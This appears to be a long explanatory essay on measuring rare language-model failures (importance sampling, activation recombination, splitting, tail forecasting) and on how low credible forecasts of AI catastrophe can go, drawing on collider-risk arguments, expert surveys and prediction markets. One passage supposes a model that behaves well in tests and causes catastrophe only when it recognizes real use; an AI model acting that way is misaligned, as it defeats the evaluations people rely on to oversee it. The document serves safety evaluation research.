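Suppose a developer tests 65,536 random inputs and sees no failures. The chance of this result is 99.9993 percent if the failure probability is 10⁻¹⁰, and even closer to 100 percent if it is 10⁻²⁰. By Bayes' rule, the result shifts the odds between the two values by less than one part in 100,000. Yet at 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure with probability 10⁻¹⁰ would happen about once every four days, and one with probability 10⁻²⁰ about once in 110 million years.

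Adding a floor to the count doesn't help. Add-one smoothing turns the zero into 1/65,538, or about 1.5 in 100,000, in both cases, which would mean 38,000 failures a day. If the developer tested 4.3 billion inputs and still saw no failures, the estimate would fall to about 2 in 10 billion, because with no failures it depends only on how many inputs were tested. The rule of three has the same limitation, although it is meant only as an upper bound.

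To compare better methods, Wu and Hilton needed failures that an ordinary test would miss but a huge one could measure. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code. They counted it as a failure when the model gave its highest score to a particular token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind and selected up to 256 tokens whose failure frequencies were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was then limited to roughly 65,536 runs of the model.

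### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws test inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common. It corrects for the change with inverse-probability weighting, multiplying each failure by the input's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one.

Suppose 10 percent of the new inputs cause a failure, and each failing input is a million times as likely as under the original distribution. In 1,000 draws, about 100 fail and each counts as one millionth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 10⁻⁶/1,000, or 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling would need about a billion inputs to produce 100 failures.

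The simpler of Wu and Hilton's two versions makes an input token more likely if it tends to raise the target token's score. It treats each position separately, so it can miss failures that require a combination of tokens, such as two identical tokens at the end. The other version starts with a whole input and changes one token at a time, favoring changes that raise the target's score.

The estimate is correct on average only if the new distribution gives some probability to every failing input, which is the full-support condition again. Even then, the estimate is zero whenever the search finds no failures. Wu and Hilton imagine an extreme case in which a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody has a practical way to find an input with a given hash, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

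### Recombining a model's activations

Quadratic logit decomposition, also from Wu and Hilton, can estimate a probability without finding a failing input. It uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, from just before it turns them into token scores.

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations for each.
2. Find the smallest departure from typical activations that would make the model choose the target token.
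3. Split each record into a part that lies in the direction of this departure and a remainder.
4. Pair every part with every remainder, and calculate the share of pairs that would produce the target.

Pairing every part with every remainder from 65,536 inputs gives about 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose a failure needs an unusual part and an unusual remainder, each of which occurs in 1 in 10,000 inputs. Six or seven inputs will have the unusual part and about as many will have the unusual remainder, but probably none will have both. About 43 of the combinations will have both, which gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 100 million.

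This is correct if the part and the remainder are independent, but the method only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. The true probability is zero if the two unusual values never occur together, and 1 in 10,000 if they always do. Wu and Hilton found that extra samples improved the method only up to a point, and that it remained worse than importance sampling. This suggests that the error came from the independence assumption.

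They still see promise in the approach for training models. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to showing it failures that somebody has already found. Lowering an estimate based on activations might also prevent undiscovered failures.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often a model's response reaches 20,000 tokens, a failure that wastes computing time. Of 1,000 random prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10 percent led to responses of at least 878 tokens. Their program kept those prompts and varied them at random, rejecting any change that took the response below 878 tokens. Of the resulting responses, 10 percent reached 1,719 tokens. Another round raised the threshold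 to 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the responses above it reached 20,000.

The estimate is the product of these shares, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. It took 3,700 runs of the model, and the same number of independent prompts would have produced only about one such response.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to activations instead of prompts. They measure progress by the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the model outputs the target when this margin reaches zero. Their program works as follows:

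1. Start with 2,000 sets of activations from random inputs.
2. Set a threshold that about 40 percent of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again. Move each copy in 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the surviving shares.

If 40 percent of examples survive each of twenty rounds, the overall probability is 0.4²⁰, or about 1 in 100 million. Each round's share is easy to estimate from 2,000 examples, even though the product is tiny.

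The random steps follow a formula for how common different activations are, and the result depends on how that formula treats extreme values. Parulekar and Liu checked this on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal input. A bell curve gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of the tokens, compared with one for the formula they adopted, which allows more extreme values. The steps can also reach activations that no real text would produce. The method takes 300 to 400 times as long as quadratic logit decomposition.

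### How to score an estimate of zero

Wu and Hilton score estimates with the Itakura-Saito loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

This loss is a proper scoring rule that depends only on the ratio of q to p, so an estimate ten times too high gets the same penalty whether the true probability is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. Either error would barely change the Brier score. But as the estimate p falls towards zero, q/p grows without limit, so an estimate of zero has an infinite loss.

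To avoid this, Wu and Hilton replace each estimate x with axᶜ + b. They choose a, b and c to minimize loss on tokens with known true probabilities, leaving out the token they are scoring. The constant b is a prediction floor, since an estimate of zero becomes b. The table gives the average loss after this adjustment. The constant guess represents ordinary sampling, which would almost always return zero.

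| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

A loss of 1.48 is equivalent to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high.

Parulekar and Liu object that nobody could fit these constants for a real failure, because its true probability is unknown. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss puts the floor in the score and leaves the estimate alone. It is the integral, from t = q to t = p, of

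(t − q)/(t + ε)^α.

The loss adds up the distance from the true probability q at every point between q and the estimate p, giving more weight to points near zero. The small constant ε keeps that weight finite at zero. The loss is still lowest when p equals q, so it remains proper, unlike a log score with a floor. Parulekar and Liu then multiply the loss by q^(α−2) so that the same relative error counts about equally however rare the failure is.

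The exponent α sets how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At α = 1.5, it penalizes both equally. At α = 2, with ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura-Saito loss. The first four rows of the table below ignore ε, which has little effect on them, and the last row uses the values from Parulekar and Liu's tests.

| Estimate | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
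| 100 times too high | 16 | 3.6 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too low | 16 | 94 |
| Zero, when the truth is 1 in 100 million | 103 | 30,000 |

The choice of α changes which method is best. These are the average losses for the smallest and largest models:

| Method | α = 1.5, one layer | α = 1.5, four layers | α = 2, one layer | α = 2, four layers |
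|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17 | 28 | 670 | 4,500 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 47 | 8 | 860 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 225 | 707 | 84,000 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 456 | 380 | 312,000 | 279,000 |

Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more, and a few of its estimates are far too low. With α = 2, those few estimates dominate its average loss. In the two-layer model, hexadecimal input alone accounts for 93 percent of that loss. A developer deciding whether to release a model may reasonably prefer a method that errs on the high side, though someone who has to investigate every alarm may not.

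Importance sampling ranked first in Wu and Hilton's comparison but last in Parulekar and Liu's. The main reason is probably its many estimates of zero, which Wu and Hilton's fitted constant had replaced with a plausible number. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved that method's results. The penalty for an estimate of zero still depends on ε. When they varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the losses for importance sampling changed a great deal, but the comparison between splitting and quadratic logit decomposition hardly changed.

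The "true" probabilities are uncertain too. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency has a typical error of 48 percent. When Parulekar and Liu excluded tokens with fewer than 20 or 50 occurrences, splitting no longer consistently beat quadratic logit decomposition at α = 1.5.

### Harmful responses to a fixed prompt

A single token is a poor proxy for a harmful response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given request when it samples its tokens at random. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. When it sampled 10,000 responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 percent of the requests.

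Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling by drawing responses from an altered copy of the model that is more likely to comply. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no failures 95 percent of the time.

Mixing the original model's probabilities into the altered model's at every token guarantees full support. This is an action floor in the sampling program, and the only resource it uses is computing time. But a floor on each token does little to limit the weights of long responses in the estimate. If the original model has a mixing weight of one half, a 100-token response can have a weight of up to 2¹⁰⁰, because it can be that many times less likely under the mixture than under the original. Choosing one of the two models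 at random for each whole response, with equal probability, would limit the weight to 2.

Liu and colleagues' program generates many partial responses with the original model rather than an altered one. At intervals, it groups the responses by how likely they are to end in failure. It then copies responses in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting their weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is correct on average even if the program groups the responses badly.

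One test of the method used TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. For one prompt, the probability of a toxic story was about 1.2 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples, direct sampling would estimate the probability as zero 84 percent of the time, while one version of the method did so in only 3 percent of runs. But that version's estimates were not much more accurate. Their standard deviation was 2 in 100,000, which is larger than the probability itself and only about a third smaller than direct sampling's.

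Sampling from the original model also helps if researchers later broaden the definition of a failure. For another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic and reused their old samples. One version of their method gave an estimate within about 1 percent of the reference value. Two methods that sample from an altered distribution, including Angell and colleagues', gave estimates about 60 percent too low, because their samples were concentrated on stories that were toxic under the old definition.

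### Extrapolating to deployment

Even perfect estimates for every test prompt leave out the prompts that arrive only after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst of these will be from the riskiest prompts in a small test. They call the chance that a prompt produces an unwanted behavior its elicitation probability, P. Their method has three steps:

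1. Give each prompt the score −ln(−ln P), which rises with P.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
3. Extend the line to predict the highest score among a larger number of prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln P for the riskiest prompt by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln P has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have an elicitation probability of about 0.2 percent, and the riskiest of 100,000 about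 1.7 percent.

Here too, a prompt with an estimated probability of zero has no finite score. In most of their tests on dangerous requests, Jones and colleagues avoided this by calculating the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword directly from the model's token probabilities. This requires no sampling, but it doesn't count responses that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, they sampled 100 responses per prompt, or 500 if fewer than ten prompts had produced the behavior.

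Researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. About 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. The forecasts, which were based on the ten riskiest prompts, were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts.

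Many small risks can add up, so the riskiest prompt is not always the main concern. Jones and colleagues also used tests of 1,000 prompts to forecast the chance of at least one harmful response across all the prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. They extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude because checking a forecast requires data at the larger scale, so a forecast for billions of prompts would have been easy to make but impossible for them to test.

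### When the inputs change

Each of these estimates applies to a particular prompt or distribution of prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and do not study what happens when the distributions differ.

A change in the prompts can affect the estimated risk far more than any error in the estimation. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's estimated risk from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. For the same request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated risk rose from zero to 14 percent.

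Eshra and colleagues built their prompts from random points in the space another language model uses to represent its tokens. Changing that model moved one estimate for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 from 55 percent to 0.9 percent. They therefore warn against reading their figures as failure rates in real use. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses conversations closer to real ones, but they note that it loses precision when failures are very rare.

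A low estimate still gives some assurance if the input distribution changes by a limited amount. If no input becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as it was in the test distribution, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ can rise to at most 10⁻⁶. But an attacker who finds one prompt that always causes the failure can send it every time, which raises the probability to 1.

Wu and Hilton suggest using a test distribution that gives every possible input at least some minimum probability, or floor. In principle, a good enough estimator could then detect a model that behaves well in tests and causes a catastrophe only when it recognizes that it is in real use. But the floor would be extremely low. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁸⁸ sequences of 40 tokens. If all were equally likely, a failure triggered by only one of them would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸⁸, whereas the rarest failures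 in Wu and Hilton's tests had a probability of about 10⁻⁹.

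## How low a forecast of AI catastrophe can credibly go

Tests can show how often a language model fails on a given kind of input, but nobody can run the world many times to count how often AI kills a tenth of humanity. Estimates of that risk rest on arguments and judgment. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that relying on arguments in this way limits how low a credible risk estimate can go. They were writing about particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth.

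### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report calculates that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of causing a disaster. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given that". If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the second term is 1 in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering the calculated risk from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion would reduce the total by only 0.1 percent.

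This is the mixture formula for a floor. Here e is the chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk given a flaw replaces the uniform distribution. Nobody imposes this floor, and further checks can lower it.

Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model implying that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on calculating them correctly. Many such errors would not overturn a safety argument, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often such arguments fail.

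Long arguments have more places to go wrong. One analysis of the RHIC, a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, put the risk of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

The RHIC's safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies have survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however common such disasters are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running.

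### Is the risk after a flaw just a guess?

The least certain number in the formula is the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what this risk should be for the Large Hadron Collider. The table shows how much the result depends on it, assuming a calculated risk of 1 in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
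|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The total probability is high only if a flaw in the report would make the disaster much more likely than the report says. For example, the calculation that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning could be wrong because someone rigged the draw, but the ticket's chance would hardly rise unless they rigged it for that ticket. People can therefore be confident in some very small probabilities.

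A flawed analysis can make a risk estimate too low or too high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the collider case, Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected analysis put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original figure.

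If an argument for a low risk is flawed, the best available estimate of the risk is the one a reader would make from all the other evidence. That estimate is still a judgment, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that the argument can't fail. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 paper, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Even if the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw were both 1 in a trillion, the total risk would be 10⁻²⁴, which is 10 million billion times 10⁻⁴⁰.

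Another objection is that the same reasoning would inflate the estimated probability of any imaginable disaster, such as the world ending because a person drops a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the expected losses cancel. That means the risk shouldn't affect whether someone drops the pencil, but it leaves the probability of the disaster unknown.

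If an argument is flawed, 10,000 mutually exclusive disasters cannot each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, because the chances would add up to 10 and the total cannot exceed 1. The more such disasters a person imagines, the less probability each can have on average. A disaster should get a higher-than-average probability only if there is some reason to expect it, and people disagree about which reasons are good enough.

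Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept a risk calculated at 1 in a billion as it stands. The 10 percent chance that they are right still raises the estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

### Forecasts of AI-caused catastrophe

No calculation comparable to those in the collider reports exists for AI, so the available numbers are people's judgments. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 and defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe.

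| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Superforecasters were more worried than experts about smaller disasters. The superforecasters' median probability that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70 percent, compared with 62 percent for experts and 35 percent for the public.

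Forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on how it is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. According to an online summary, the experts gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. But a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could count as catastrophic in the survey, whereas the institute's definition requires about 800 million deaths. The summary's figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull far above the median.

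The institute's 2022 tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Under the 10 percent definition, the median superforecaster gave AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 a probability of about 2 percent, and the median AI expert gave it 12 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38 percent and 3 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

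The gap was even wider in a later project with 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent.

By Ord and colleagues' formula, a skeptic who thinks there is even a 1 percent chance that the concerned group's 20 percent is right must put the overall risk at 0.2 percent or higher. An overall estimate of 0.12 percent therefore allows at most a 0.6 percent chance that the concerned group is right. The skeptic may reply that a strongly held opinion isn't much evidence. Karger and colleagues found that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

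The tournament also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at predicting others put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 percent, and the worst fifth put it at 7 percent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. The paper suggests that the best predictors understood their opponents' arguments better. But people who assume others share their views will predict well if those views are typical and badly if they are extreme, so the pattern doesn't show who is right about the risk.

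To put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in a million, a forecaster needs an extraordinarily reliable argument. Suppose the forecaster would switch to 2 percent, the experts' figure for slow progress, if that argument turned out to be flawed. The chance of a flaw must then be below 1 in 20,000. It is hard to see how an argument about future technology and politics could be that reliable.

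Much lower forecasts are reasonable over short periods. A risk of 0.08 percent spread evenly over four years is about 1 in 260,000 per week. A floor on these forecasts therefore has to be defined for a specific period, or a forecaster who applies it every week will overstate the total risk.

### What errors about AI progress imply

Forecasters have recently been too cautious about what AI can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with events and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.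 Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

The 2022 tournament shows the same error. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what AI actually achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
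|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, superforecasters would have given the combination a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and experts about 1 in 500. But the results are not independent, because one mistaken belief about the pace of AI would explain all four misses. Ord and colleagues warn that several small probabilities can all be wrong together when they depend on the same argument.

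Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The median forecast was 12.6 percentage points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress also underestimate the risk of catastrophe, but the institute's conditional forecasts limit the size of the correction. Suppose someone accepts the experts' figures for 2100 and considers only the slow and rapid scenarios. With a 20 percent chance of rapid progress, the risk is 3.6 percent. Raising that chance to 80 percent brings the risk to 8.4 percent, or 2.3 times as much. Even certainty of rapid progress would raise it only to 10 percent. Evidence about benchmarks cannot show whether the 10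 percent is too high or too low, because that depends on how people and AI systems would behave in a world that doesn't exist yet.

Forecasters can be wrong about AI capabilities and still be right about their effects. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risk. The record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will not become very capable soon, but a much weaker reason to prefer any particular probability of disaster.

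### Floors that come from the question

Some low forecasts are higher than the forecaster's actual belief because the forecasting site doesn't accept a smaller number. Metaculus, a large forecasting site, accepts probabilities between 0.1 and 99.9 percent. For questions about quantities, it adds a small uniform distribution to every forecast to prevent extreme log scores, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

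The effect of the minimum depends on how the site combines forecasts. Suppose one person puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a million and another puts it at 1 percent. The site raises the first forecast to its minimum of 0.1 percent. This raises the ordinary average only from 0.50 to 0.55 percent, but it raises the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers' product, from 0.01 to 0.32 percent.

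Forecasters can also have a reason to enter the minimum whatever they believe. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum discussion, quotes a half-joking comment on a Metaculus question about human extinction by 2100. The commenter recommends entering the lowest possible probability, because the forecaster earns points if humanity survives and nobody will care about the score if it doesn't. The log score is proper only if forecasters expect to receive it whatever the outcome.

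Rounding to whole percentages raises the lowest nonzero forecast to 1 percent. In one experiment in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, researchers told participants that a medicine's side effects had a likelihood of 0.1 or 0.01 percent, then asked them to estimate their personal risk in whole percentages. The lowest answer above zero was therefore 10 or 100 times the stated risk. If the true risk is 0.1 percent, rounding up to 1 percent adds about 0.007 nats to the expected log loss, while rounding down to zero makes the expected loss infinite.

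The format of the question can affect a forecast far more than rounding does. The organizers of the 2022 tournament surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

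| Question | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The answers differ by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. Both formats influence the answers, since people rarely use percentages far below 1% in everyday life, while a list that includes odds of 1 in 10 million encourages tiny answers. Most respondents probably had no definite number in mind before someone asked.

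The way a question is asked can affect even experts' forecasts, although they have usually thought about the subject before and should be harder to sway. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The choice of form affected the answers to every prediction question, even though the two forms should produce consistent forecasts.

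No standard correction exists either. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* surveyed 2,500 people, and their average estimates of a fictional patient's risk of death differed between the percentage and "x in 100" formats, although the two mean the same thing. The study of side effects found higher perceived risks with frequencies than with percentages in three of its four cases. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* sometimes found higher perceived risks with percentages.

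Forecasters can also answer a different question from the one readers have in mind. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented 23 percent as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best description of events. An expert could be sure that 23 percent of colleagues would choose it and still give the scenario itself a different probability. The institute revised its report after a critic explained the error.

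*Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post about the tournament, describes a more basic difficulty. People usually treat a very small probability as zero, but greatly overestimate it when asked to think about it. A survey about catastrophe requires people to think about such probabilities, so it may raise the estimates it is meant to measure.

### Prices of unlikely outcomes

Betting markets don't use survey questions, but their prices have floors too. At Kalshi's minimum price of one cent, a trader who is certain an event won't happen can earn only about 1 percent before fees by betting against it. If the payout is a year away, that may be less than the interest on a savings account.

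Prediction markets can overprice unlikely events, and the possible error grows with the time until a contract settles. Suppose interest rates are 4 percent and the market pays no interest on stakes. A guaranteed dollar in one year is worth about 96 cents now, so a contract on an impossible event can trade at up to about 4 cents without giving anyone a reason to bet against it. If the contract settles in 24 years, it can trade at up to about 61 cents. Bürgi and colleagues describe earlier research on the InTrade market that fits this explanation. Long-dated contracts on unlikely events were too expensive, and the error disappeared near closing. A contract on human extinction has another problem, which is that no buyer could ever collect.

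Even for ordinary events, the error in low prices is hard to pin down. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analyze 588 million trades on Polymarket. They calculate the return on contracts bought below 10 cents and held to the end, in three ways:

| How they weight the purchases | Return on contracts under 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Every dollar equally | −19.3% |
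| Every contract equally | −6.3% |
| Every event equally, combining its related contracts | +4.1% |

The first figure is so uncertain that its 95 percent confidence interval includes zero. The sign changes in the last row because that row counts each event only once, and events with many related contracts, such as an election with a long list of candidates, tended to have worse returns. Cheap contracts on politics and cryptocurrency lost money, while those on sports made money. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) likewise cites research on American baseball and hockey in which bets on favorites, not longshots, were overpriced. No standard discount can therefore convert a price of 2 cents on an AI disaster into a probability.

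### How many questions would settle a disagreement

Resolved questions can in principle show whose small probabilities are right. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many unlikely events a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another gives each 1 in 10,000. Each event that doesn't happen shifts the odds towards the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.0009, while each one that does happen shifts them towards the first by a factor of ten.

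| Resolved questions | Chance of no events if 1 in 1,000 is right | Chance of no events if 1 in 10,000 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 6,300 | 0.2% | 53% |

To keep the chance of picking the wrong forecaster at or below 5 percent, whichever one is right, we need about 6,300 questions. That is about 37 tournaments the size of the one in 2022, with every question about an event this rare. We would then choose the first forecaster if at least three of the events happened. We would expect 6.3 events if that forecaster is right and 0.63 if the other is.

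The calculation assumes independent events, so it would not apply to thousands of questions about bank failures in one year, since a single crisis could cause many of the failures. A good record on other rare events, such as earthquakes, is also weak evidence that a forecaster understands AI. Unlike a language model's failure rate, the probability of an AI catastrophe this century cannot be measured over repeated trials, because there will be only one.

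### When a small probability meets a vast loss

A probability floor can dominate a decision if the possible loss is large enough. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2007, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an enormous number of people by magic if refused. Suppose the victim may not give any threat a probability below 1 in a billion. If the stranger threatens a trillion people, the expected number of deaths from refusing is at least 1,000, so paying seems justified. If the victim still hesitates, the stranger can raise the expected deaths by threatening more people, because the floor stays the same.

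One reply, from Robin Hanson, is that the probability should fall as the claimed stakes rise. If N people's lives depend on one person's choice, only about one person in N can be in that position, so the claim starts with a probability of about 1/N. The expected loss then stops growing with the number of lives at stake. Cromwell's rule permits these small probabilities because they are above zero, but a fixed floor does not. An awkward consequence of the reply is that people would also doubt strong evidence that their choices really do affect a vast number of others.

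Another reply is to cap how bad any outcome can count as being. If the worst possible loss counts as 8 billion deaths, an outcome with a probability of 1 in a billion adds at most eight expected deaths. But it is hard to justify a point beyond which additional deaths don't matter.

Some philosophers would instead ignore sufficiently small probabilities, which is the opposite of a floor. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon put the limit at 1 in 10,000, and in 2019 Bradley Monton suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Whether a risk falls below any such limit depends on how people divide up their choices. If 10,000 decisions each carry an independent 1 in 20,000 risk of the same disaster, each risk is below Buffon's limit, but together the decisions have a 39 percent chance of causing the disaster.

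*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. The experts' forecasts support this. A 1 percent chance of at least 800 million deaths by 2030 means at least 8 million expected deaths, and even their 0.08 percent forecast for slow progress gives 640,000. These numbers are large enough to take seriously without a probability floor or a count of future generations. The paper also notes that risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

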